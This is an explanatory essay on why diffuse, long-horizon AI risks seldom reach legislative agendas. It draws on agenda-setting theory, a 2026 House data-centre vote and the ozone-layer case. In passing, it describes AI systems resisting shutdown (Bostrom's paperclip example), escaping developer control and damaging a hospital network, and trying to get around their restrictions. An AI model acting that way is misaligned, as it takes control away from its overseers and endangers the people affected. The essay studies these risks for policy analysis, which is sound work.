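# How diffuse, long-horizon AI risks enter or fail to enter policy agendas

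## What diffuse, long-horizon AI risks and policy agendas are

A policy agenda is the short list of problems that officials are seriously attending to at a given time. Governments face far more problems than they can attend to, so most stay off the list, and these are not always the smallest. Only some risks from artificial intelligence (AI) make the list. Legislatures have moved fairly readily against deepfakes (fabricated images or recordings of real people), where each case has a victim who can testify. They have moved slowly on harms that would build up over years, affect everyone a little, or arrive after current members have left office.

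In September 2026, in the same week that current and former employees of the AI company Anthropic warned publicly that AI could end humanity, US House Speaker Mike Johnson chose to bring up a bill on data centres and electricity costs. He gave no sign of planning a broader push to regulate AI, as Solender reported in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (2026). Bills on the safety of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, got no floor time. St. George (2026), in *AI regulation stalls in Congress as House votes on data center costs*, expected no vote on them soon.

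### The policy agenda and the route to a vote

Political scientists distinguish several agendas. Media researchers have mostly studied the public agenda, which is the set of issues that ordinary people think important. Policy scholars study the issues that officials attend to. In *A Failure to Communicate*, Wolfe, Jones and Baumgartner (2013) criticized the two groups for rarely connecting their findings, and warned against assuming that attention passes in a straight line from the press to the public to the government. What a government does also changes what the public wants from it.

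The political scientist John Kingdon distinguished two agendas within government. The governmental agenda is the list of subjects to which officials, and people outside government who work closely with them, are paying serious attention. The public-health review *What Enables and Constrains the Inclusion of the Social Determinants of Health* quotes his definition in full. The decision agenda is the much smaller set of issues up for an active decision. *Understanding the conditions that influence the roles of midwives in Ontario* uses this distinction to trace how midwifery did or did not reach the decision agenda in Canada. By September 2026, the risk of human extinction from AI had certainly reached the public agenda, and arguably the governmental agenda too, because dozens of members of Congress were calling for action. Of the AI subjects in that week's news, only data-centre costs were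 on the House's decision agenda.

An issue moves from one list to the next in several steps, and at each one somebody can decline to act. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025) describes the usual route. A member introduces a bill and the Speaker refers it to a committee. The committee receives far more bills than it can examine in detail, so its chair picks a few for a hearing or a markup, the meeting at which members amend a text and vote on whether to send it to the full House. A bill the committee sends on goes on a calendar, where it may sit until the Congress ends, because the majority party's leaders decide what comes to the floor. They can use suspension of the rules, a fast procedure that allows 40 minutes of debate and no amendments but requires a two-thirds majority, or have the Rules Committee write special terms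 for the bill. A single senator can block the Senate's quick route, and the slow one usually needs three-fifths of the chamber. Both chambers must then agree on the same text before it goes to the president.

Congress enacts few of the measures its members introduce. In the first fourteen and a half months of the Congress that began in January 2025, lawmakers introduced 14,273 measures and enacted 79, or about one in 180, according to GovTrack figures published by TribLive. Floor time is also short. The House was in session for 113 days and just under 378 hours between 3 January and 31 August 2026, according to the Congressional Record's *Résumé of Congressional Activity* (2026). Leaders could add hours, but *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (Signé, 2026) treats limited attention and resources as the basic condition that policymakers everywhere work under.

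The data-centre bill, the Ratepayer Protection Act, went through this process about as smoothly as a bill can. It would have state regulators consider standards under which data centres, and not other customers, pay for the grid upgrades that data centres need. Roll Call's *Bill aimed at voter anger over data centers passes House* (2026) reports that it passed 52 to 0 in committee, then 417 to 3 on the floor under suspension. As introduced, the bill covered any customer with a high enough peak demand. The committee narrowed it to facilities that use their power mainly for computing, which placed the blame on one industry instead of many, and groups representing other heavy users, including the steel industry, dropped their objections.

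House leaders had been non-committal about a floor vote until the autumn. Santaliz (2026), in *Scoop*, attributes the change to pressure before the November elections, when Democrats were attacking Republican incumbents over energy prices and seven in ten Americans opposed a data centre in their area. The bill obliges states to consider the standards but not to adopt them, and Martin Heinrich, the senior Democrat on the Senate's energy committee, said it would not meaningfully address the costs. It also still had to pass the Senate. So a problem can reach the decision agenda with a remedy that requires little of anyone, and a weak remedy may even make that easier.

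### Diffuse, long-horizon and structural risk

A diffuse risk has causes and victims spread so widely that no identifiable group bears most of the harm or the blame. A long-horizon risk would do most of its harm after the terms of the officials who would have to act on it. Structural risk is the risk of harm from how AI changes incentives, institutions or the distribution of power, rather than from a single accident or misuse.

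These properties often occur together, but not always. The cost of higher electricity prices is spread thinly across a great many households, but those households live in particular districts, see the loss on a monthly bill, and can blame a nearby data center. A risk can also be long-horizon for one official and not for another, because House members serve two years and senators six. In September 2026, the former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon wrote that AI developers believe the technology could kill everyone by the end of the decade. That date falls after the next term of every House member but within the term of any senator elected that November. People who share his expectations would say that loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system, is not a long-horizon risk. Most legislators have not behaved as though they agree, and their horizon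 is the one that matters for explaining agendas.

The main examples can be sorted reasonably well by whether anyone can identify the victims and how soon the harm occurs. The placements below are rough, and those in the lower rows depend on forecasts that experts dispute.

| Harm | Can anyone point to the victims? | When would the main harm fall? |
|---|---|---|
| Deepfakes of private people | Yes, a named person in each case | Now |
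| Chatbot harm to minors | Yes, a child and a family | Now |
| Job loss | Partly: workers know they lost a job, but often not whether AI was the cause | Some now, more if automation spreads |
| Concentration of power in a few firms or officials | Hardly: everyone else loses some say | Over years or decades |
| Gradual loss of human influence, as institutions come to need people less | No | Over years or decades, with no clear start |
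| Loss of control | Not yet; potentially everyone | Unknown, with serious estimates starting at a few years |

The risks in the upper rows are the ones that produce incidents, and incidents have driven a good deal of AI policy. In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) credit high-profile cases of discrimination, opacity and surveillance with several early policy shifts. Their examples include the pushback against a discriminatory algorithm in British visa decisions and a Californian law that makes automated accounts identify themselves. Job loss is hard to place and falls in the middle. It has many victims, but employers seldom state a cause in redundancy notices, and an employer who is cutting staff anyway may have reasons to credit AI or to avoid mentioning it.

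### Sudden catastrophe and slow accumulation

One weakness of the table is that it puts loss of control near the gradual loss of human influence. Both lack present victims and lie mostly in the future, but loss of control is the plot of many films, while the gradual loss of influence is hard to describe. Looking at how each harm would come about helps distinguish them.

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes two ways AI could lead to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an irrecoverable decline in humanity's prospects. On the decisive hypothesis, the catastrophe comes from abrupt, large-scale events, which she associates with a superintelligence, an AI system that outperforms humans at achieving goals. The standard illustration is a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which such a system is given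 the goal of making paper clips, works out that people might switch it off, and gets rid of them. On the accumulative hypothesis, less severe disruptions build up over a long period and weaken society's resilience until a further shock triggers an irreversible collapse.

On the decisive path, a single AI system has reached all the important infrastructure, so its actions cascade through everything at once. The feedback runs only towards that system's own goals. On the accumulative path, many different AI systems cause local damage in different sectors, and the damage in one sector feeds back into the others. Only some infrastructure depends on these systems.

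Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2035 called MISTER, for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance, trust erosion, economic destabilisation and rights infringement. Deepfakes become almost impossible to tell from real footage. Criminals hack household devices and link them into networks to attack power grids. Governments of all kinds adopt mass surveillance, citizens start to censor themselves, and trust in the press and public institutions erodes, while automated trading makes markets more volatile. Then a cyberattack hits power grids on three continents, and the weakened system cannot withstand it.

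Kasirzadeh offers this scenario only as an illustration, and it is thin evidence. She doesn't estimate how likely any step is or say where the critical thresholds lie. This is also a political problem, because without an agreed threshold, an official in any given year can truthfully say that this year's increment is small. She compares the process to greenhouse gas emissions, each of which seems minor, and the comparison holds for the politics as well. Her scenario does end in a sudden, continent-wide blackout, but legislators would probably see that as a cybersecurity failure and legislate about cybersecurity.

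In 2019, Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe sorted AI risks into accident, misuse and structure. In an accident, a system does something its makers and users did not intend. In misuse, somebody uses a system to do harm on purpose. Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued that these two categories cover only the last step in a chain of causes, and that a third should cover structure, meaning the incentives and circumstances in which people build and use AI. For example, a military might acquire sensors good enough to find an adversary's missile submarines. The sensors work as designed and nobody misuses them, but the adversary can no longer count on surviving a first strike, which makes a crisis between the two countries more dangerous.

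The two schemes divide risks differently. A decisive catastrophe of Bostrom's kind is a very large accident. Kasirzadeh's accumulation includes both misuse, such as the attacks on power grids, and structural changes, such as the slow loss of trust. The older scheme is useful for studying agendas because its categories differ in who can be blamed. An accident can be blamed on a developer, and misuse on whoever misused the system, so legislators know roughly whom a law should bind. But structural harm may involve thousands of people who each did something lawful and sensible.

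Extinction and structural erosion differ in how readily they prompt legislators to act, though people often group both under "long-term risk". Extinction seems distant to most legislators, but it is vivid because it would happen at a particular moment and can be explained in one sentence. This is presumably part of why members of Congress proposed kill switches and select committees within days of the September warnings. Structural erosion is neither sudden nor vivid. If employers need people slightly less each year, no single event forces a committee to hold a hearing.

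### Two claims about crowding out

Crowding out happens when attention to one problem reduces the attention left for another. People who work on AI policy make two opposite accusations of crowding out.

One argument is that concrete harms crowd out diffuse ones, because deepfakes, chatbots and electricity bills use up the limited attention lawmakers can give to AI. Jennings, Bevan and colleagues (2011) provide support for the general premise in *Effects of the Core Functions of Government*, which examined the annual speeches in which six governments, including that of the United States, set out their priorities. When the economy, defence, international affairs or the running of government took up more of a speech, the rest of the agenda narrowed. But that is competition between whole fields of policy. Deepfakes and loss of control might compete in the same way, or they might share committees,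 expert staff and even bills, so that attention to one increases attention to the other.

The House's data-centre vote suggests that, if crowding out does happen, competition for floor time may not be the main cause. A bill under suspension takes 40 minutes of debate, out of several hundred hours in a year. A more plausible cause is that passing one bill satisfies lawmakers' political need to be seen acting on AI. Passage gave them what Santaliz, in *House votes to curb AI data center costs* (2026), called "a tangible response" to a pre-election flashpoint, which leaves them less reason to look for another.

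The reverse complaint is that talk of extinction distracts from harms people already suffer, such as biased decisions and surveillance. It comes from a long-standing rift among researchers. Kasirzadeh cites an interview in which Geoffrey Hinton, the computer scientist who left Google to speak about existential risk, said his concerns differed from those of the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru, which he did not consider "existentially serious". For those on the other side, a legislature that spends its hearings on hypothetical superintelligence fails to hold companies to account for what their products do today.

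Stix and Maas argue that the rivalry itself does damage. A community that fights over policymakers' attention as if it were a fixed quantity risks looking like a set of interest groups, and all its members may lose influence. They point to nanotechnology, where a public quarrel in 2003 turned into a caricature of the field. They also argue that near-term problems affect how vulnerable societies will be to later ones, which is close to Kasirzadeh's position. If she is right that present harms accumulate into catastrophe, a law against surveillance would also help reduce existential risk. But even connected problems can compete for policymakers' attention.

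Both accusations could be true if attention to any one AI harm reduces attention to the others, and both could be false if interest in one increases interest in the rest. If concrete harms crowd out diffuse risks, attention to loss of control or concentration of power should fall when deepfakes or electricity bills get more attention, and legislators who have just passed an AI law should be less willing to take up another. If talk of extinction crowds out concrete harms, people who have just heard a warning about extinction should report less concern about bias or surveillance than people who have not.

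## Theories of agenda setting and what they predict for slow risks

Both accusations of crowding out assume that officials have limited attention. Most theories of agenda setting start from a similar limit but differ on what makes attention move and what it leaves behind. Nearly all the classic work predates modern AI and deals with problems such as smog, oil spills and nuclear power, so applying it to AI takes some interpretation.

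### Cycles and bursts

In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), the economist Anthony Downs described a five-stage "issue-attention cycle". In the first stage, a problem exists and may already alarm experts, but the public pays little attention. A dramatic event then makes the public alarmed about the problem and euphorically confident that the country can fix it if it tries. In the third stage, people realise how much a solution would cost and that many of them benefit from the cause of the problem, as drivers benefit from the car use that causes congestion. Interest then gradually declines, partly because another issue is entering the second stage. In the last stage, the issue gets only occasional attention, though agencies and programmes created at the peak often continue.

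Downs thought a problem was most likely to go through the issue-attention cycle if most people do not suffer much from it, if a majority or a powerful minority benefits from its causes, and if it is not intrinsically exciting. The gradual loss of human influence to AI fits all three conditions fairly well. Extinction is a more exciting subject, so by Downs's reasoning it should hold public attention longer.

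Downs based his cycle on impressions, without counting anything. Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, looked for it in 2,071 changes to the organisation of the US federal government between 1933 and 1982, covering every body that the government created, replaced or abolished. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade, but activity did not fall back to its starting level. In the five areas where they could compare the periods before and after a peak, it averaged 66% higher afterwards. As they acknowledge, reorganising an agency isn't the same as changing policy, so this is indirect evidence about attention. It does suggest that a short burst of attention can be useful if it leaves behind an office with staff, a budget and a legal duty, because nobody then has to argue that the subject is the government's business when it comes up again.

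Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones gave a different account of the bursts in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993). Congress cannot deal with every issue at once, so it leaves most of them to small communities of committee members, agency officials and interest groups, who make minor adjustments out of public view. A community that controls both the institutions in charge of an issue and its image, the way people think of it, has what Baumgartner and Jones called a policy monopoly. Opponents break the monopoly by changing the image and finding another venue, such as a court, a state legislature or a rival committee. A new image attracts new venues, whose hearings and rulings spread it further, so a policy can change very little for decades and then a great deal in a few years.

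Their best-known case is civilian nuclear power. In the 1950s the Atomic Energy Commission and a single joint committee of Congress together controlled nuclear policy, and most people associated nuclear power with progress and cheap electricity. From the late 1960s critics raised safety questions and took them to the courts, state regulators and other committees, and by the end of the 1970s the old arrangement had ended.

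In *The Politics of Attention* (2005), Jones and Baumgartner argue that governments ignore weak signals until the evidence passes some threshold, and then overcorrect. US budgets fit this pattern, with many tiny changes, a few enormous ones and few in between. A slow risk may give off only a weak signal for a very long time. If Baumgartner and Jones are right, the response will come late and all at once, and its content will depend on which ideas happen to be available. Their account also suggests that people worried about a slow risk could turn to state governments, where an issue that stalls in Congress may do better.

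### Streams and windows

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), John Kingdon tried to explain why an idea's time comes when it does, drawing on 247 interviews with people who worked on health and transport in and around the federal government. As Signé recounts, he developed his three streams from the "garbage can" model of organisations, in which problems, solutions and decision-makers move about more or less independently.

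The problem stream contains the conditions that officials might decide to act on. They learn of these through indicators (statistics that track a condition), feedback on existing programmes, and focusing events, which are sudden, fairly rare harmful events that officials and the public learn of at about the same time. In the policy stream, specialists spend years floating, criticising and combining proposals, and those that survive tend to be workable, affordable and acceptable to other specialists. The politics stream consists of elections, interest groups and the national mood.

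A policy window is a short period in which a recognised problem, a ready solution and favourable politics coincide. Someone then has to join the three together. Kingdon called this person or group a policy entrepreneur, who invests time, money or reputation in pushing a problem and a solution onto the agenda. Anyone who misses a window must "bide their time until the next opportunity comes along", as Kingdon is quoted in Maricopa Community Colleges' *Policy Streams and “Windows” of Opportunity*.

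Policy windows are short and drafting is slow, so a solution has to exist before a window opens. *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs* (Cairney 2017) includes having a solution ready as one of the three. People who worry about loss of control can propose mandatory testing, incident reporting or a power to halt a model's release, whatever the merits of each. But it's much less clear what a bill against the gradual loss of human influence would contain, so people who worry about that risk might have no proposal ready even if a window opened.

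Kingdon's account leaves some routes onto the agenda for risks that never produce a crisis. Some policy windows open on schedule, when a budget falls due or a programme needs renewing, and a proposal can be attached to a bill that Congress has to pass anyway. Advocates also have some freedom in how they define the problem. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, describe Kingdon's framework as a theory of situations where people can think about the same problem in more than one way. When a chatbot encourages a teenager to harm himself, a legislator might see a defective product, a mental-health problem or an early sign that developers cannot control what they build, and each interpretation points to a different committee and a different law.

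### Sudden events and creeping crises

Kingdon used "focusing event" loosely, to include even an official's personal experience. In *After Disaster* (1997), Birkland narrowed the term so that he could study it across earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. Under his definition, the event must be sudden and relatively rare, and it must do harm or reveal the possibility of future harm. The harm must fall, or threaten to fall, on a definable area or community. Policymakers and the public must also learn of the event at virtually the same time, which leaves officials and companies little chance to manage the story before it gets out. Birkland called these "potential" focusing events because nobody can know beforehand how much attention one will attract.

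*During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) reviews the effects of such events. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. School shootings get at least as much attention but seldom produce laws, because in a bitter dispute each side fills the debate with its own account of the problem. A single event often isn't enough. Research by Kristin O'Donovan, cited in the paper, suggests that policy windows tend to open after people have experienced a problem through several events.

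Loss of control could produce an event that meets Birkland's criteria. If an AI system escaped its developer's control and damaged a hospital network, the event would be sudden, rare and concentrated, and legislators would probably learn of it from the news at the same time as the public. The gradual loss of human influence would not meet the criteria of suddenness, concentration or simultaneous discovery, because people would notice it at different times in different workplaces, if at all.

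In *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2020), Arjen Boin, Magnus Ekengren and Mark Rhinard named threats of this second sort "creeping crises". A creeping crisis threatens widely shared values or life-sustaining systems and develops over time and across borders. Smaller precursor events foreshadow it, attention to it comes and goes, and the authorities deal with it only in part. Antimicrobial resistance is one of their examples. They ask why such threats persist when people usually know about them. Each precursor looks like a local incident, and the responsible agency deals with that incident and moves on. This description closely matches Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis.

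The concept is better at explaining past crises than at anticipating new ones. Investigators can trace the precursors of a crisis once it has broken out, but a threat that lasts ten years and then fades may never become a case study. Boin and his colleagues explain why authorities miss some slow threats, but they don't estimate how often slow threats turn serious, which an official would need to know when deciding how many warnings to heed.

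### The arithmetic of a term in office

An example shows why elected officials might neglect a risk they fully understand. Suppose a disaster has a 2% chance of happening each year, and a prevention programme would cut this to 1%. The chance of at least one disaster in *n* years is 1 − 0.98ⁿ without the programme and 1 − 0.99ⁿ with it.

| Period | Chance of disaster without the programme | Chance with the programme |
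|---|---|---|
| Two years (a House term) | 4% | 2% |
| Six years (a Senate term) | 11% | 6% |
| Thirty years | 45% | 26% |

Now suppose that the disaster would cost $200 billion, and that a programme costing $1 billion a year would halve the annual risk from 2% to 1%. The programme would save $2 billion a year on average, twice its cost. But a House member who votes for it spends $2 billion for certain over a two-year term, and raises the chance that the term passes without a disaster only from about 96% to 98%. In the roughly two terms in every hundred when the programme prevents a disaster, voters see nothing happen. The incentive to vote for it would be weak even if voters were attentive, and Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra's work on American elections suggests that voters reward spending on relief but not on preparedness.

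The example makes short-sightedness look more inevitable than it is. Many members serve for decades, and one who expects a thirty-year career has a nearly even chance of being in office when the disaster comes. Parties and agencies last even longer. The constant 2% is also a simplification. If the danger grows as AI systems become more capable, officials can infer less about the next year from a quiet one than they may think.

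A harm that accumulates slowly may never produce a disaster during any official's term, even if the harm is certain. Suppose that each year people lose 1% of their remaining influence over decisions. They would lose about 2% of their influence over a two-year House term and 26% over thirty years.

### Acting before the harm

Governments sometimes pay for prevention, and the political scientist Rob DeLeo has tried to explain when. DeLeo (2010), in *Anticipatory‐Conjectural Policy Problems*, used H5N1 bird flu to examine whether Birkland's idea of a focusing event could apply to a problem that had not yet substantially harmed the population in question. His book *Anticipatory Policymaking* (2015) added nanotechnology and global warming. Ordinary policy problems involve harm that is already occurring, whereas concern about anticipatory problems comes from the prospect of a future catastrophe.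 The debate is therefore about conjectures on how likely, severe and imminent the harm is, and whether it will happen at all.

DeLeo considered the three usual ways a problem gets officials' attention: focusing events, feedback and indicators. In an interview for Murphy's *Getting Ready for Disaster*, he describes focusing events as reactive because they come after the damage. Feedback is of limited use because it requires an existing policy to evaluate. He puts most of his hope in indicators. Forecasts and near-misses can also stand in for a disaster, but both tend to need indicators to be convincing.

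DeLeo's main evidence is bird flu. From 2004 to 2007, small outbreaks in Southeast Asia slowly produced human cases, never more than 120 a year. No pandemic followed, but Congress passed several preparedness laws. *Information Matters…Sometimes* (2017) contrasts this with the swine flu pandemic of 2009 and the Ebola epidemic of 2014, when cases accumulated within months. Those crises went straight onto the agenda but led to few new national laws or programmes, because officials were busy managing the emergency and policy entrepreneurs had no time to organise. With bird flu, specialists had time to work out proposals and their sponsors to collect votes.

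The statistical evidence tentatively points the same way. *During Disaster*, by DeLeo and his co-authors, compares worldwide case counts for several diseases with mentions in the Congressional Record over 103 quarters from 1995 to 2020. About eight additional human cases of bird flu in a quarter were associated with roughly a third more entries. Swine flu, which infected hundreds of thousands of people, had no effect that the model could reliably detect, so mentions did not simply rise with the number of people infected. However, entries in the Record measure only talk, and a model of six outbreaks provides little evidence about why members talked.

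DeLeo finds that officials usually ignore indicators that build up gradually, as Congress largely ignored the Ebola outbreaks of the 1990s. When they do take notice, he argues, substantial policy change is much more likely than after a rapid build-up. This second claim relies heavily on the case of bird flu. That one success refutes the view that governments only ever react, but it doesn't show how often gradual build-up leads to policy change, or whether it would do so outside public health.

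The later paper with his co-authors considers how long a threat lasts as well as how fast its indicators grow. A brief outbreak with few cases soon loses attention. A threat that stays small but lasts for years, such as bird flu, gives officials repeated reminders and time to prepare. By this reasoning, a long series of minor AI incidents might do more to prompt legislation than one moderately serious incident, provided that people see the minor ones as instances of the same problem.

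A rising number becomes a reason to act only when somebody persuades officials that it signals a coming crisis. As Kingdon wrote, "data do not speak for themselves". Bird flu had advantages that AI lacks, because public health has a long tradition of counting cases and few people dispute the counts. DeLeo contrasts these counts with average temperatures, which industry groups and conservatives have attacked to weaken the case for climate policy. Loss of control over AI has no agreed unit of measurement. Tests can measure what an AI system can do, but investors see a rising score as progress, while people who fear the technology see it as danger. It is hard to say what one would count to track the slow loss of human influence.

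Forecasts extend the indicators into the future. Influenza experts could combine current cases with the precedent of the 1918 pandemic to tell officials roughly what a bad outcome would look like. Losing control of an AI system has no such precedent. Forecasters can offer probabilities, but a legislator who doubts them has no earlier case to check them against and can easily find an expert who gives a lower number.

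Near-misses may draw attention to a risk without anyone being harmed, and Birkland's definition of a focusing event allows for them, since an event may qualify by revealing the possibility of future harm. But near-misses can also reassure people. In experiments on hurricanes that Robin Dillon, Catherine Tinsley and Matthew Cronin published in 2011, people who knew of earlier storms that had done no damage were less inclined to protect themselves, unless the account stressed how narrowly the damage had been avoided. If an AI system is caught trying to get around its restrictions, one legislator might conclude that such systems are dangerous and another that the safeguards worked.

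According to DeLeo and colleagues, most laws passed before a disaster prepare for the hazard rather than make the systemic changes that might avoid it. The bird flu laws reorganised emergency powers and shielded vaccine makers from lawsuits, which would help in a pandemic but do little to prevent one. The equivalent for AI is likely to be a reporting system or a response plan rather than a limit on what companies may build. Such preparation may not be worth much for a risk whose worst outcome is irreversible.

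Successful prevention is also hard to demonstrate. As DeLeo told Murphy, nobody could judge how good the bird flu planning had been, because the outbreak never came. A programme that cannot show results is easy to cut at the next budget. Limited attention makes this worse, according to the Centre on Constitutional Change's *Why Isn't Government Policy More Preventive?*, a summary of research on Britain. Limited attention also helps explain why governments there promote their reforms with the slogan "prevention is better than cure" but fall short of it in practice.

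### Blame, costs and issues nobody raises

A risk may have good indicators and a persistent advocate and still fail to reach the policy agenda because nobody seems to be at fault. In *Causal Stories and the Formation of Policy Agendas* (1989), Deborah Stone argued that a bad condition becomes a policy problem when people come to see it as the result of human action rather than fate. She sorted causal stories into four types by whether somebody acted on purpose and whether they meant the outcome. In an accidental story, neither is true. In an intentional story, somebody meant the harm. In an inadvertent story, people acted deliberately but did not foresee or want the result. In a mechanical story, agents such as machines or people following orders carry out someone else's will.

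Most politics consists of moving a condition from one causal story to another. A company whose product has hurt someone will prefer to call the harm an accident, while its critics will say the company knew the product was dangerous. Harm from deepfakes fits the intentional story almost perfectly, which must be part of why legislators find it easy to act on. Loss of control fits the inadvertent story, in which a small number of developers are to blame for carelessness. Structural harm has too many causes to fit any of these stories well. Stone thought such complex explanations were of little use in politics because they leave nobody to hold responsible and no obvious place to intervene.

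In *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), James Q. Wilson classifies policies by who bears the costs and who gets the benefits. People with a lot at stake organise, and people with little at stake mostly don't. Costs and benefits can each be concentrated on a few people or spread across many, which gives four kinds of politics. The AI examples here are illustrations added to Wilson's scheme.

| Costs fall on | Benefits go to | Wilson's name for it | A possible AI example |
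|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, thinly | Everyone, thinly | Majoritarian politics | Paying for public resilience out of general taxes |
| Everyone, thinly | A few | Client politics | Subsidies for chip makers |
| A few | A few others | Interest-group politics | Copyright rules that set AI firms against publishers |
| A few | Everyone, thinly | Entrepreneurial politics | Safety duties on the handful of firms that build frontier AI |

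Rules on frontier AI belong in the last row, where Wilson thought it remarkable that any law passes. The firms have strong reason to oppose such rules, while each citizen has little reason to lobby for them. Some of the people who would benefit from action on a long-horizon risk are children or not yet born, so they can't vote. Wilson credited the laws that do pass to entrepreneurs who can rouse the public, often with the help of a scandal. He had in mind people like Ralph Nader, the campaigner for car safety.

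The Ratepayer Protection Act is in the same row, but it passed the House almost unopposed. Wilson's scheme is based on what people expect a law to cost them, and the industry had little to fear from a bill that only required states to consider charging data centres.

The theories above concern issues that somebody has raised. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz pointed out in *Two Faces of Power* (1962) that power also works by keeping issues from coming up, and in a follow-up paper they called the result a non-decision. Powerful people can shape values and procedures so that only issues that don't threaten them come to a vote, and people with a grievance may not raise it because they expect to fail.

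Critics replied that nobody can observe a decision that wasn't taken, and that a town may never debate its air because its residents don't mind the smoke. In *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971), Matthew Crenson answered by comparing Gary and East Chicago, neighbouring steel towns in Indiana with similarly dirty air. East Chicago passed a pollution law in 1949, but Gary waited until 1962. Crenson attributed the delay largely to the dominance of one company, US Steel, whose reputation for power discouraged debate without much open lobbying. The two towns may have differed in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive. Still, it involves a diffuse harm and a concentrated industry, as frontier AI does. Preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject, could have a similar effect by closing the venues where an issue would otherwise come up.

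### Criticisms and replies

The most common complaint about Kingdon's theory is that people can identify a policy window only afterwards. If a bill passes, the window was open. If it fails, one can say either that the window was never open or that policy entrepreneurs mishandled it, and no evidence could settle which is true. Cairney suggests that the flexibility of Kingdon's concepts explains both his popularity and why most scholars apply them superficially. Mukherjee and Howlett (2015) object that Kingdon does not specify in advance who the agents are or how they interact. Indicators have also received little close study. DeLeo notes that nearly 69% of the studies in a 2016 review of Kingdon's framework referred to them, but the great majority did so in passing.

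Defenders of the framework reply that researchers can define a window without looking at the outcome. They can count an election, a change of minister, an expiring law or a disaster above a set size as an opening, then see what got through. Much of the 2024 book by DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis is advice on measuring the streams this way. The reply works for windows that appear on a calendar but is weaker for the "national mood", which researchers are always tempted to infer from the outcome.

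Event studies have a related weakness, because researchers tend to choose events that had effects. Anyone who begins with the *Exxon Valdez* will conclude that oil spills change the law. Birkland started with the events rather than the policy changes, so his data included disasters that Congress ignored. Baumgartner and Jones counted hearings and news coverage across decades, including periods when little happened. These methods are improvements, but they don't help much with slow risks. A list of events omits any problem that never produced one, and a count of hearings won't reveal a problem that never got one until somebody thinks to look for it. Crenson's method of comparing places with the same problem may work better here, though it needs a pair of similar places.

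The theories may also apply less well outside the United States. Most of them grew out of the US federal system, where dozens of people can stop a bill and it may take a wave of attention to get past them all. A parliamentary government with a secure majority can legislate on a slow risk because a minister wants to. *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process* notes that even within the United States, focusing events work differently in different periods and policy areas.

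### Four predictions

Despite these problems, the theories agree enough to yield four predictions about AI that evidence could contradict.

1. When other urgent subjects take up more of officials' time, attention to slow AI risks should fall. Within AI policy, monthly counts of hearings and bills can test the first accusation of crowding out. If the counts for concrete harms and for slow risks rise and fall together, the prediction is wrong there.

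2. Sudden and visible events should raise attention within days or weeks, after which most of it should fade. Loss of control should therefore gain from incidents and public warnings, while the gradual loss of human influence should stay near the bottom of the agenda whatever happens. A steady rise in attention to structural risks on the strength of reports and statistics alone would count against this, and in favour of DeLeo's slower route.

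3. Attention should turn into law mainly where somebody had worked out a proposal before the attention arrived. Where nobody had, the result should be hearings, statements and perhaps emergency spending. Legislators who wrote substantial laws from nothing in the weeks after an event would be evidence against it, as would well-prepared bills that did no better than improvised ones.

4. Where a proposal would impose costs on a few organised firms for the benefit of everyone, it should stall or lose its binding parts, unless an entrepreneur or a sudden event brings the wider public in. Opposition should do most damage in quiet periods, when hardly anyone else is watching. If binding duties on frontier AI developers pass about as often as measures that cost those developers nothing, Wilson's scheme is a poor guide to this field.

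## Historical case: the ozone layer

Governments have at least once restricted a profitable product because of a harm that nobody could yet see. In the Montreal Protocol, signed in September 1987, industrialised countries agreed to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals then common in refrigerators, foams and spray cans. Chemists expected CFCs to thin the ozone layer, the part of the upper atmosphere that absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. The harm was diffuse and mostly decades away, while the costs of regulation fell on a few organised firms. By Wilson's reasoning, such a proposal should stall unless an entrepreneur or a sudden event rouses the public. In the usual account, the event was the discovery of a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, which British scientists reported in 1985 and which alarmed governments into signing the treaty.

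### A warning from chemistry

Manufacturers liked CFCs because they do not burn, poison people or corrode metal. In 1973 the British scientist James Lovelock, who had detected them in the air over the Atlantic, wrote that they posed "no conceivable hazard". Lawrence Hall of Science's *A Mystery Solved* recounts that he later found this was wrong.

In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, worked out where CFCs go. Nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down, so they drift up into the stratosphere, where strong ultraviolet light splits off chlorine atoms. Each chlorine atom then goes through a cycle of two reactions:

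Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

In the first reaction, the chlorine takes an oxygen atom from a molecule of ozone (O₃). In the second, a loose oxygen atom frees the chlorine, which can then react with another ozone molecule. One chlorine atom can therefore destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. Some CFCs also last for more than a century, so the damage would continue long after factories stopped making them.

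Molina and Rowland called for a boycott without having observed any ozone loss. IGSD's *How the Montreal Protocol Put the Stratospheric Ozone Layer on the Path* (2025), a history by an environmental policy institute, charts the effects of both their warning and the 1987 treaty. The public could act on the warning because spray cans accounted for about half of American CFC use and anyone could buy a roll-on deodorant instead. Spray can sales fell before the federal government acted.

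In 1977 Congress allowed the Environmental Protection Agency to regulate any substance that "may reasonably be anticipated" to harm the stratosphere and so endanger health. Richard Benedick, later the chief American negotiator, told a Senate committee in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* (2005) that Congress had deliberately set a low threshold, since the agency did not have to prove that harm was occurring. In 1978 federal agencies banned chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) from almost all spray cans.

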